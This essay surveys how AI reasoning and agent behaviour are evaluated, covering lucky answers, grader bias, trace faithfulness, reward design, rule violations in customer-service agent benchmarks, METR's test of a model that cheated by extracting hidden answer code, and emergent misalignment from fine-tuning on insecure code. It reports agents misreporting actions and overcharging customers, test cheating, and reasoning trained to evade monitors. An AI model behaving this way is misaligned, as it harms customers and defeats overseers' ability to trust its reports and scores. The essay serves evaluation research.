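Difficulty also matters, as one can see by extending a formula that Ye and colleagues use. Let *s* be the chance that a model reasons soundly, and *g* the chance that unsound reasoning still reaches the right answer. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning is

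*g*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *g*(1 − *s*))

Suppose *g* is 0.1. A model that reasons soundly on 80% of problems will reach about 2% of its correct answers through unsound reasoning. On harder problems, where it reasons soundly only 5% of the time, that share rises to about 66%, even though *g* is the same. This may partly explain the result on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the models got only 13 of 31 problems right.

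Stronger models also seem less likely to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning on the same questions. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, chose 32 questions that a small model had sometimes answered correctly but never with sound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and the smaller o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Both rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions prone to this fault.

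The 16% figure for the physics questions is also uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions and AI models labelled all of them, but the two sets of labels agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled the disagreements, which included 16 of the 24 critical cases. Yeadon and colleagues add that access to the correct answers may have made subtle errors easier to miss. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that a wholly invalid argument was much rarer than a false statement somewhere in the solution.

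### One prompt, two hidden worlds

An evaluator can sometimes identify a lucky answer without grading the reasoning. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave a model a table of five candidates and asked which one met all the requirements. One entry that could affect the answer was missing. The instructions defined a missing entry as "unknown", not "no". The model could look up the entry with a single tool call or reply that the answer was not established.

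Each prompt had two hidden versions, which looked identical to the model. In one, the missing entry left a single qualified candidate. In the other, it left no uniquely qualified candidate, so the correct answer was "not established". A model that named the apparent winner without checking the entry would be right in the first version and wrong in the second.

A program detected such guesses by trying each possible value of the missing entry. If the correct answer depended on that value, any candidate the model named without looking at the entry was unsupported. The program didn't need to know the real value.

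In 64 tests, Qwen3-32B made 21 unsupported claims, of which 11 were right and 10 wrong. It got 54 answers right (84%), but what it had seen supported only 43 of them (67% of all tests). When the program supplied the missing entry after each unsupported claim, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

Bronder then ran 512 new tests, in which the same model made 33 unsupported claims. He restarted each of those 33 cases from the point where the model had answered. The model always withdrew its answer when given evidence against it and always kept it when given evidence for it. A reply of the same length that contained no information, which gave the model only another chance to think, changed none of the answers. Advani found something similar in small models, whose reasoning usually got slightly worse when he asked them to criticise it and often improved when he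 gave them the relevant facts.

It is hard to say how common such guesses are, because the rates varied and the tables were artificial. Qwen3-32B guessed in a third of the cases in one experiment and 6% in another, while Google's Gemma 4 looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its tests. The design of the experiments is more useful than the rates, because it makes a fault in the process affect the outcomes. If an evaluator runs both versions of every prompt, a model that always names the apparent winner can't score more than 50%.

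### Graders that know the answer

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade other models' reasoning, and often give the grader the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether having the answer helps by asking eight models to find the first false step in solutions to physics problems, with and without an answer marked as known to be correct.

Knowing the answer appeared to help the graders a great deal. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796 (guessing would give 0.5). But a program that ignored the physics and only compared each final answer with the correct one would have scored higher, at 0.888. It would have flagged 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and none of the sound ones.

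When graders had the true answer, they found more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 0.299. For the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error, the share flagged changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). So there is no evidence that the true answer helped graders find these errors, even though the instructions warned them that a correct answer can follow from a false step.

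Yeadon and colleagues then took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the graders that each wrong answer was the correct one. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the graders had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer.

In 177 cases, a grader had identified the exact step where the solution went wrong without seeing any answer. The graders passed only two of these flawed solutions when told the true answer, but passed 98 when told that the solution's own wrong answer was correct. Stronger graders were no less likely to be misled. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given a false answer that matched the solution's.

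This resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people, except that a final answer can give a grader new evidence about the reasoning. In this sample, 45% of all solutions contained an error, compared with 16% of those with correct answers. A grader that trusts the answer it is given has good reason to be less suspicious of a solution that reaches the same answer.

A false equation remains false whatever the final answer is, so a grader that drops a correct objection because the conclusion looks right isn't much use for finding faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Wrong reference answers also occur outside experiments that introduce them deliberately. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged that 16 had incorrect or defective reference answers.

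An evaluator can reduce the problem by having the grader give a verdict before it sees the answer. Graders that did this and then revised their verdicts correctly identified the faulty step in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start and 26% when they never had it. They still withdrew some correct objections, so the evaluator should also keep the original verdicts and report separately how many errors the grader found in solutions with correct answers.

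It is less clear whether graders should check one step at a time. Guo and colleagues found that this helped, especially when they also gave the grader a list of common errors. QwQ-32B's F1 score, which combines how many flawed solutions a grader catches with how often its objections are right, rose from 53% to 74%. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, checking step by step made graders slightly worse. That study hid the later steps from the grader, while Guo and colleagues showed them. A grader may need to know where an argument is going to judge whether a step makes sense.

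### Is the trace the process?

Even a perfect grader would grade only what the model wrote. A trace is *faithful* if it accurately shows how the model reached its answer, but a model could in principle write a valid argument for an answer it reached some other way.

Mang and colleagues studied what they call miracle steps, where a solution jumps to a correct result without deriving it. In one example, a model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then tried the right one. It checked that pair only for *n* = 1 and declared it the only solution.

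To find out where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without writing out any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had been faulty in other ways.

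Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of these answers during training. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, and that a model might also narrow down the answer using clues in the question. Either way, the model often had some access to the answer before it wrote any reasoning, so the faulty derivation may not have produced it.

A faulty reasoning trace is ambiguous evidence of how a model reached a correct answer. If the model remembered the answer, its success wasn't a fluke and it may give the same answer every time, but that success is weak evidence of how it would do on a new question. A sound trace is ambiguous too, since the model may have built the argument around an answer it already had.

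The physics graders provide more direct evidence. When Yeadon and colleagues paired 50 sound solutions with false answers, the share the graders flagged rose by 58 percentage points. Of the 199 new objections, 165 (83%) blamed a step in the middle of the solution. Only the supplied answer had changed, so it must have caused most of these objections, yet the graders reported mistakes in the physics. Perhaps the false answer made them search harder and misjudge a step they would otherwise have accepted. Even so, a reader of the objection wouldn't learn what had prompted it.

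Ye and colleagues cite similar findings about reasoning models. In 2025, Baker and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that written reasoning often fails to reveal the cues that drive a model's behaviour. According to Yeadon and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found with their 2026 benchmark, MonitorBench, that written reasoning is less informative when a planted hint mainly affects the final answer than when extra information shapes the intermediate steps. If this holds generally, an evaluator should trust written reasoning more for tasks that a model can't do without working through the steps.

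Traces can still reveal mistakes. In one of Bronder's cases, Qwen3-32B wrote that the missing entry could change the answer. It then ruled that candidate out because it couldn't confirm the entry as a "yes", which the instructions had forbidden. A reader could see the mistake without knowing anything about the model's internal computation.

An error in a trace doesn't always mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal language so that a program, rather than human or AI graders, could check them. The models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same steps in isolation. They may have learned the rule but failed to apply it in the middle of a long proof.

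Faithfulness may not matter much to a mathematician, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion even if the model remembered the theorem and invented the proof afterwards. A doctor usually can't rely on a model's diagnosis in the same way, because the facts it cites about the patient may all be correct and still leave the diagnosis uncertain. If the diagnosis was determined by something the trace doesn't mention, she can't learn that from reading the trace.

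### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers often train reasoning models by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding each solution that reaches the right answer. This *outcome reward* is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but the coin puzzle solution would earn it in full. Guo and colleagues blame outcome rewards for much of the faulty reasoning they found. They may be right, but they didn't compare their models with similar ones trained differently.

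By the earlier formula, a model's average outcome reward is *s* + *g*(1 − *s*). This average rises if the model reasons soundly more often, which raises *s*, or finds better shortcuts, which raises *g*. Outcome rewards therefore don't necessarily increase the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning. If *g* stays at 0.1 while *s* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, that share falls from 29% to 9%.

Ye and colleagues' results fit that pattern. Before training, 26% of the model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% after training with outcome rewards. The two figures come from different sets of problems, so the size of the fall is unknown. But some faulty reasoning survived, and outcome rewards did not penalize it when the final answer was correct.

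The alternative to rewarding only the outcome is a *step reward*, for which a separate model scores every step of a solution. When Ye and colleagues added the average step score to the outcome reward, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised that average. Its accuracy across five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for the model trained on outcomes alone. The gap was larger for a smaller model from another family, at 15.7% compared with 23.6%.

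They had more success using the step scores only to choose which solutions the model would learn from. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and their method keeps the correct ones with the highest step scores and enough incorrect ones for balance. It then applies the ordinary outcome reward. The better of the method's two versions reached 51.7% accuracy, and flawed reasoning behind correct answers fell from 8% to 6%.

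The step scores weren't especially good at finding flaws. When the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers, they removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem. A rubric might require checking that no step divides by zero, or proving a pattern instead of testing a few cases. They then trained a small model to score each solution from 0 to 10 using these rubrics, and used that score as the reward.

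With this training, the number of miracle steps in the sample fell from 175 to 50. Some harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model was writing longer solutions with more room for slips. The model was also given 1,024 attempts per problem on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. At least one attempt was correct and soundly reasoned 26.7% of the time with outcome rewards, and 62.6% of the time with rubric rewards.

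The last figure needs some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged which solutions were sound. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. But even a good judge will make mistakes over 1,024 attempts. If 50 of them reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 64%. Such errors could inflate both models' scores, so they don't explain the difference between them, but the true success rates may be lower than reported.

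### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Training a model on a process score can make that score weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones look careful. A careful-looking solution then has an 82% chance of being sound. If training teaches the model to make 70% of its unsound solutions look careful, that chance falls to 56%, even though the model reasons no worse.

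In Ye and colleagues' experiment, step scores rose while accuracy suffered. This is a mild example, because anyone reading the long, repetitive solutions would have noticed the problem. A model could also learn to hide its faults, which would be more worrying. Yeadon and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' finding that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can produce reasoning that evades the monitor.

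Rubrics with specific requirements make it harder for solutions with faulty reasoning to score well, but don't prevent it. Even among solutions that Mang and colleagues' scoring model gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. A model that learned to write more such solutions would receive full rewards for them.

Mang and colleagues argue that their model wasn't simply padding its solutions, because longer ones were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). This doesn't settle the matter, since harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. A better test would be to take several solutions to the same problem, add unnecessary steps to some, and see whether their scores rise.

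Developers already keep some test questions out of training, and they could keep some graders out too. Ye and colleagues partly did this by using one model to score the steps and Claude to do the final check. But two graders may miss the same errors, so human experts should also read a sample of solutions without knowing how each model was trained. An evaluator can also use tests like Bronder's, which compare a model's claims with the evidence it has seen. A model can't pass these consistently just by making its reasoning look more careful.

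## Completed tasks with improper steps

Agents change records and spend money, so a faulty process can affect people even when the task ends as it should. Suppose an airline's AI agent moves a passenger to the right flight but never checks that the caller is the passenger. The booking is correct, so a metric that measures only outcomes will count this as a success.

The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a metric of this kind. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the final database shows the return and no other change, and if its messages contain two figures she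 needs, 54.04 and 41.64.

Scoring the end state allows the conversation to vary, since customers phrase requests differently and agents can look things up in different orders. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final database was correct, so a program can mark the result. They acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. The software blocks some violations, such as using a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent must avoid others itself, such as charging for the wrong number of bags.

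### Auditing the whole procedure

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term *corrupt success* for cases where an agent reaches the correct end state but breaks a required rule or misreports what it did. The paper's method for finding these cases, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reads (looking something up), writes (changing a record) and messages to the user, then compares them with each other and with the policy.

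In their example, a passenger wants to move a $200 booking to 7 March, and the policy sets a $50 fee for late changes. The agent should read the booking, tell the passenger the fee, wait for a yes and then write the change. Four integrity checks cover what could go wrong:

- *Policy compliance* fails if the agent changes the flight before the passenger agrees.
- *Policy faithfulness* fails if it tells the passenger that changes are always free.
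- *Execution consistency* fails if it says it has changed the flight but hasn't.
- *Data faithfulness* fails if it says the original ticket cost $150.

Two further checks test whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered their direct questions. Each check scores 1 or 0, as does the benchmark's own result. Cao and colleagues multiply all seven numbers, so a single violation reduces the overall score to 0 even if the agent completed the task.

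Three models attempted each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks four times. The last two columns show pass^4 (success in all four runs).

| Model and tasks | Success rate | After voiding | Successes voided | pass^4 | After voiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
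| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, and pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%. On retail tasks, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi before the corrupt successes were voided and a lower one afterwards. The order of the models on airline tasks didn't change.

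Some of the violations were serious. Mistral quoted a passenger $69 for an upgrade, got his agreement and then charged him $209. Kimi told a passenger that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. A customer falsely told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found that her membership was "regular", but still transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member.

The final database was correct in all three cases. A broader outcome metric could catch the last two, because a passenger would wait six hours at the airport and a customer might get compensation she wasn't due. The upgrade is different because the passenger's script called for it and the correct final record included it. But he never agreed to the price, and the airline should have let him choose, whatever he would have decided.

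### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 made all the judgements that required interpretation, including those about its own runs. The researchers checked a random sample of 150 by hand and agreed with 134 (89%). They also read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 (95%).

Reading the flagged runs can't show how many violations the judge missed, so the true shares may be higher. It also can't show whether GPT-5 judged its own runs more leniently, which matters for the comparison between models because GPT-5 had by far the smallest share of corrupt successes.

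The benchmark itself caused some of the apparent violations. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking for $186, which she accepted. But the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking, and the judge recorded a failure to carry it out. Had GPT-5 made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run, because its designers hadn't allowed for a new reservation. (The run did contain a real violation, since GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer after she refused.)

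The published counts imply that Cao and colleagues used all 50 airline tasks, including the 24 that Rabanser and colleagues left out because of errors. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. But the manual review confirmed 60 of Mistral's 63 flagged airline runs, so faulty judgements can't explain most of its drop.

Voiding a success for any violation also magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose each of the six checks wrongly fails 2% of clean runs, independently of the others. About 11% of clean runs would be counted as failures, and an agent that did every run properly would have a pass^4 of only 62%.

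### Which violations matter

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the record of each run against them. The paper applies it to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect score in 58 runs, but AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

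Most of the violations AgentPex found in Claude's runs were of one minor kind. The instructions told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule 449 times, out of 723 violations in all its runs, successful or not. In a typical case, a customer asked for two cancellations, and Claude made them in the same message in which it said it would go ahead.

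Claude broke this rule in 128 of its 140 runs. The other 12 must include the ten perfect-score runs without any violation, so at least 46 of the 48 perfect-score runs with violations broke this rule. Unless most of them also broke other rules, the 83% figure mainly shows that Claude often combined a message with a tool call. That could be a real fault if the airline's software can't handle both at once, but it's hard to see how it would harm a customer.

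Claude also did arithmetic itself 11 times when the instructions required a calculator. Sharma and colleagues ask whether this kind of disobedience is a flaw or a benefit, since skipping the calculator saves time and the answer may be right. One way to decide is to measure how often the model gets such arithmetic wrong. If it almost never does, the rule may not be worth enforcing.

Another model, o4-mini, never combined a message with a tool call, but seven times it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. Claude had far more violations, but most airlines would worry more about o4-mini's seven. Skipping the identity check doesn't affect the score if every simulated customer is genuine. If an evaluator included some impostors, the outcome metric would also penalise an agent that skipped the check.

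Violation rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the number of violations depends on the rules. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a later version of τ-bench. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found far fewer violations. Agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials of tasks with explicit prohibitions. They failed those tasks mostly by leaving out something required. The benchmarks also used different models and tasks, so neither rate can be called typical.

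### Better methods that break the script

Strict checks can also penalise good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it "too rigid" to require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents often find valid methods that the designers didn't foresee. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks.

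This is a good objection to scripting every step, but an evaluator can require a few steps and leave the rest open. Anthropic's own sample grader for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and refund no more than $100. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) is stricter and requires a run to meet nine conditions, but it accepts the tool calls in any order that respects their dependencies.

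The loophole is a harder case. The agent was working for the airline as well as the customer, so the customer's better result doesn't settle whether the agent acted properly. If the policy really allowed the move, the agent broke no rule and should not have failed the benchmark. An airline that disliked the result should rewrite its policy.

Some rules make a task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under security restrictions, checks for this before judging any agent. It runs the benchmark's reference solution under the strictest policy, and if that fails, the researchers try to write a compliant solution themselves. Without this check, an agent could lose marks for breaking a rule that nobody could have followed while completing the task.

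Evaluators also have to decide whether blocked attempts at forbidden changes count against an agent. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) voids a success only if a forbidden change took effect, and just logs requests that the system refused. This is reasonable if the agent will be deployed with the same safeguard. Otherwise, the refused requests are evidence of what the agent would have done if nothing had blocked it.

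### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluator treats improper runs can change the verdict on a model. This happened when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon therefore isn't how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

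METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Its time horizon estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) under that rule, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

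A simplified example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts would therefore put the model's horizon below 16 hours, at about 16 hours or above 16 hours.

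Each way of handling the cheating runs has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success gives a model full credit for copying an answer, and the resulting figure was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

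METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. At 11.3 hours, Transformer notes, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review.)

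Counting cheating as success is the hardest treatment to defend to somebody deciding whether to use the model. Real programming problems seldom come with a hidden file containing the answer, so a success that depended on finding one is poor evidence of how the model will perform in future work. The evaluator should still check that the task was fair. Anthropic reports that METR found several tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but agents had to exceed that score to pass. Models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

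### Void, deduct or report separately

An evaluator who finds a violation in a completed task can void the success, deduct marks, or report the violation separately.

Voiding completed tasks that involve violations is simple, and it stops an agent from making up for a serious violation by doing well elsewhere. But Cao and colleagues admit that their version treats all violations as equally bad. It also overlooks violations in tasks that the agent fails. Suppose one agent completes 60 out of 100 tasks properly and fails the rest harmlessly, while another completes all 100 but changes an account without authorisation in 40 of them. Both score 60%, though a bank would much prefer the first.

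Deducting marks allows for differences in severity, but somebody has to decide how many marks to deduct for each violation. AgentPex takes a weighted average of a run's scores on several checks, then caps it at the lowest score on any check it treats as critical. The check on what the agent writes, including its tone, is critical. The check on the order of steps, which covers verifying identity before changing an account, has a lower weight and isn't critical.

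Suppose two critical checks have weight 3 and two others have weight 2. An agent that scores 85 for tone and 100 on everything else gets 85 overall because of the cap. An agent that scores zero for the order of its steps and 100 on everything else gets 80. Five points seems a small difference between slightly gushing messages and skipping an identity check. In the study, o4-mini had the highest average of the three models (62.9, against 57.6 for Claude), even though it was the only one that skipped required authentication. Sharma and colleagues also warn that two checks may penalise the same mistake, lowering the total twice.

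Reporting violations separately avoids deciding how much they should lower an agent's overall score. Rabanser and colleagues do this by keeping safety out of their overall score. But separate totals don't show whether the violations occurred in the successful runs. Suppose two agents each complete 80 tasks out of 100, and each follows the rules in 80. If the first broke the rules only in tasks it completed and the second only in tasks it failed, the first has 60 proper successes and the second has 80. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of web agents, therefore reports three figures: the share of tasks completed, the share that followed the policy, and the share that did both.

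Those three figures seem the best basis for a rating, but the evaluator should also decide before the test which violations are serious enough to void a success, and list the others by type and severity. For an airline, the serious ones might include changing an account without verifying identity and charging more than the customer agreed to pay. The evaluator would list combining a message with a tool call as a minor fault, so that a developer could decide whether to fix it.

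## Training and development history as evidence

An airline choosing an AI agent can test whether it skips identity checks. The airline could also ask the developers whether they ever rewarded the agent for finishing a task without checking identity. But their answer would be about the agent's past, and the airline is buying the agent as it is now. If the airline's tests already show how the agent behaves, it isn't obvious that its training history should count.

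### Two models with the same weights

Suppose two companies train models in different ways and, by coincidence, end up with identical *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. If they run the models with the same software, settings and instructions, both models will have the same chance of giving any particular answer to a question, so knowing which company trained which model wouldn't help anyone predict the answers.

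In other words, a model's present state screens off its history. If *W* is the system's complete present state, *H* is its history and *Y* is its answer to a given question, then

P(*Y* | *W*, *H*) = P(*Y* | *W*)

*W* has to include whatever else the system uses, such as notes an agent has saved from earlier tasks. But those notes also exist now, so they don't give the past any separate influence.

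The argument is sound, but it helps only someone who knows what the weights imply. A person with a copy of the weights can run the model on any question they choose, but they can't run it on all of them, and nobody can yet work out from the weights how it would answer the rest. Many outside evaluators don't have the weights at all. They have a set of test results, *T*, and P(*Y* | *T*, *H*) can differ a great deal from P(*Y* | *T*). Two models can pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere, and their histories may indicate how each will behave. For prediction, then, history substitutes for understanding the model's present state, and it should matter less as inspection improves.

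### Swampman and the source of a belief

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that its words meant nothing, because it had never learned them.

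Anyone who only wants to predict what Swampman will do should expect the same behaviour they would have expected from Davidson, so the example supports screening off for prediction. Davidson's own claim is that having a certain kind of past is part of what it is to mean or recognise something. Many philosophers reject it. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses from a model doesn't have to settle this dispute, though a researcher asking whether a model "understands" English may have to.

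Suppose lightning fills a computer's memory with random numbers. Someone who knows only this should assume the result is useless. Say she gives it a one-in-a-billion chance of answering four-option medical questions with 90% accuracy, and otherwise expects it to guess. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that it is accurate by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, so 20 correct answers in a row would raise the probability to over 99%. A short test can outweigh even a terrible history if those are the only two possibilities. There are usually others, because a model can also pass a test in a way that won't work elsewhere.

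On Alvin Goldman's theory, whether a belief is justified depends partly on the past. He chose this over what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "current time-slice" theories, on which justification depends only on the believer's state of mind at the time. Swampman is an awkward case for Goldman. If Swampman has beliefs at all, it starts with Davidson's belief about the boiling point of water, but no reliable process produced that belief. The belief is therefore unjustified on Goldman's theory, even though it is exactly as accurate as Davidson's.

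Suppose two models with identical weights recommend the same dose of a drug. One learned the dose from a pharmacology reference, and the other from a forum post whose author made the number up and happened to be right. A doctor who knows only that her model learned the dose from the forum has good reason to check the dose. If she then discovers that the two models are identical, that reason disappears, because the source mattered to her only as evidence of accuracy, and whatever supports one model's answer supports the other's.

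### Insecure code for a stated purpose

Researchers can study the effect of history by training models on the same outputs in different contexts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. On eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

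In a second dataset, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to say it was for educational purposes. A model trained on this dataset didn't show the effect. Somebody who read only the assistant's side of the two datasets would have had no reason to expect a difference. The effect also depends on the model being trained. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

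The educational purpose was less protective than it seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had seen a weaker sign of this in *Inoculation Prompting*. When they added the *system prompt* (an instruction that comes before the user's message) "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", their trained model gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, but the original model did not.

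Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they told the model to write its answers inside a Python code template, the rate rose to 25.0% for that mixture and was 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training on up to 10,000 benign examples after the insecure code did not solve the problem either.

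In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

An evaluator who knew about the insecure code would have a good idea of which prompts to try. Suppose one user request in 1,000 asks for a Python template, and the model misbehaves in 22.3% of those cases and never otherwise. She would need about 13,400 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of seeing one misaligned answer. If she tested only requests with the template, 12 would be enough. She would still need to run the test, but knowing the history would let her use about a thousandth as many requests.

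Training history was much less useful for predicting exact rates. On one question, about what the model would wish for, adding more insecure code to the training data sometimes reduced the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt. The experiments were also small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* is a training method that uses this dependence on context. Developers train the model with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then remove the prompt when people use the model. In a simple case, Tan and colleagues used training data in which every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model wrote in capitals but mostly answered new questions in English.

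The method also worked on emergent misalignment. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added to the insecure-code data, the model still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved on other subjects. A more specific prompt also worked, telling the model that its code often had a subtle error but that it was helpful and honest outside of code. A similarly worded placebo that left out the error didn't prevent the misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right prompt makes the bad examples less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

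Small changes in wording could matter a lot, though. One small model trained to write capitals but not Spanish did so in 75% of its answers when told to be a helpful assistant and be concise, but in 35% without "be concise".

Reading the training data isn't always enough to foresee its effects. One of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained nothing harmful, only unusual tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet models trained on it also became somewhat misaligned. A reviewer looking for dangerous examples would probably have approved it. People turned to training history because they couldn't interpret the weights well enough, but they can't yet interpret training data well enough either. For now, training history is mainly useful for suggesting tests.

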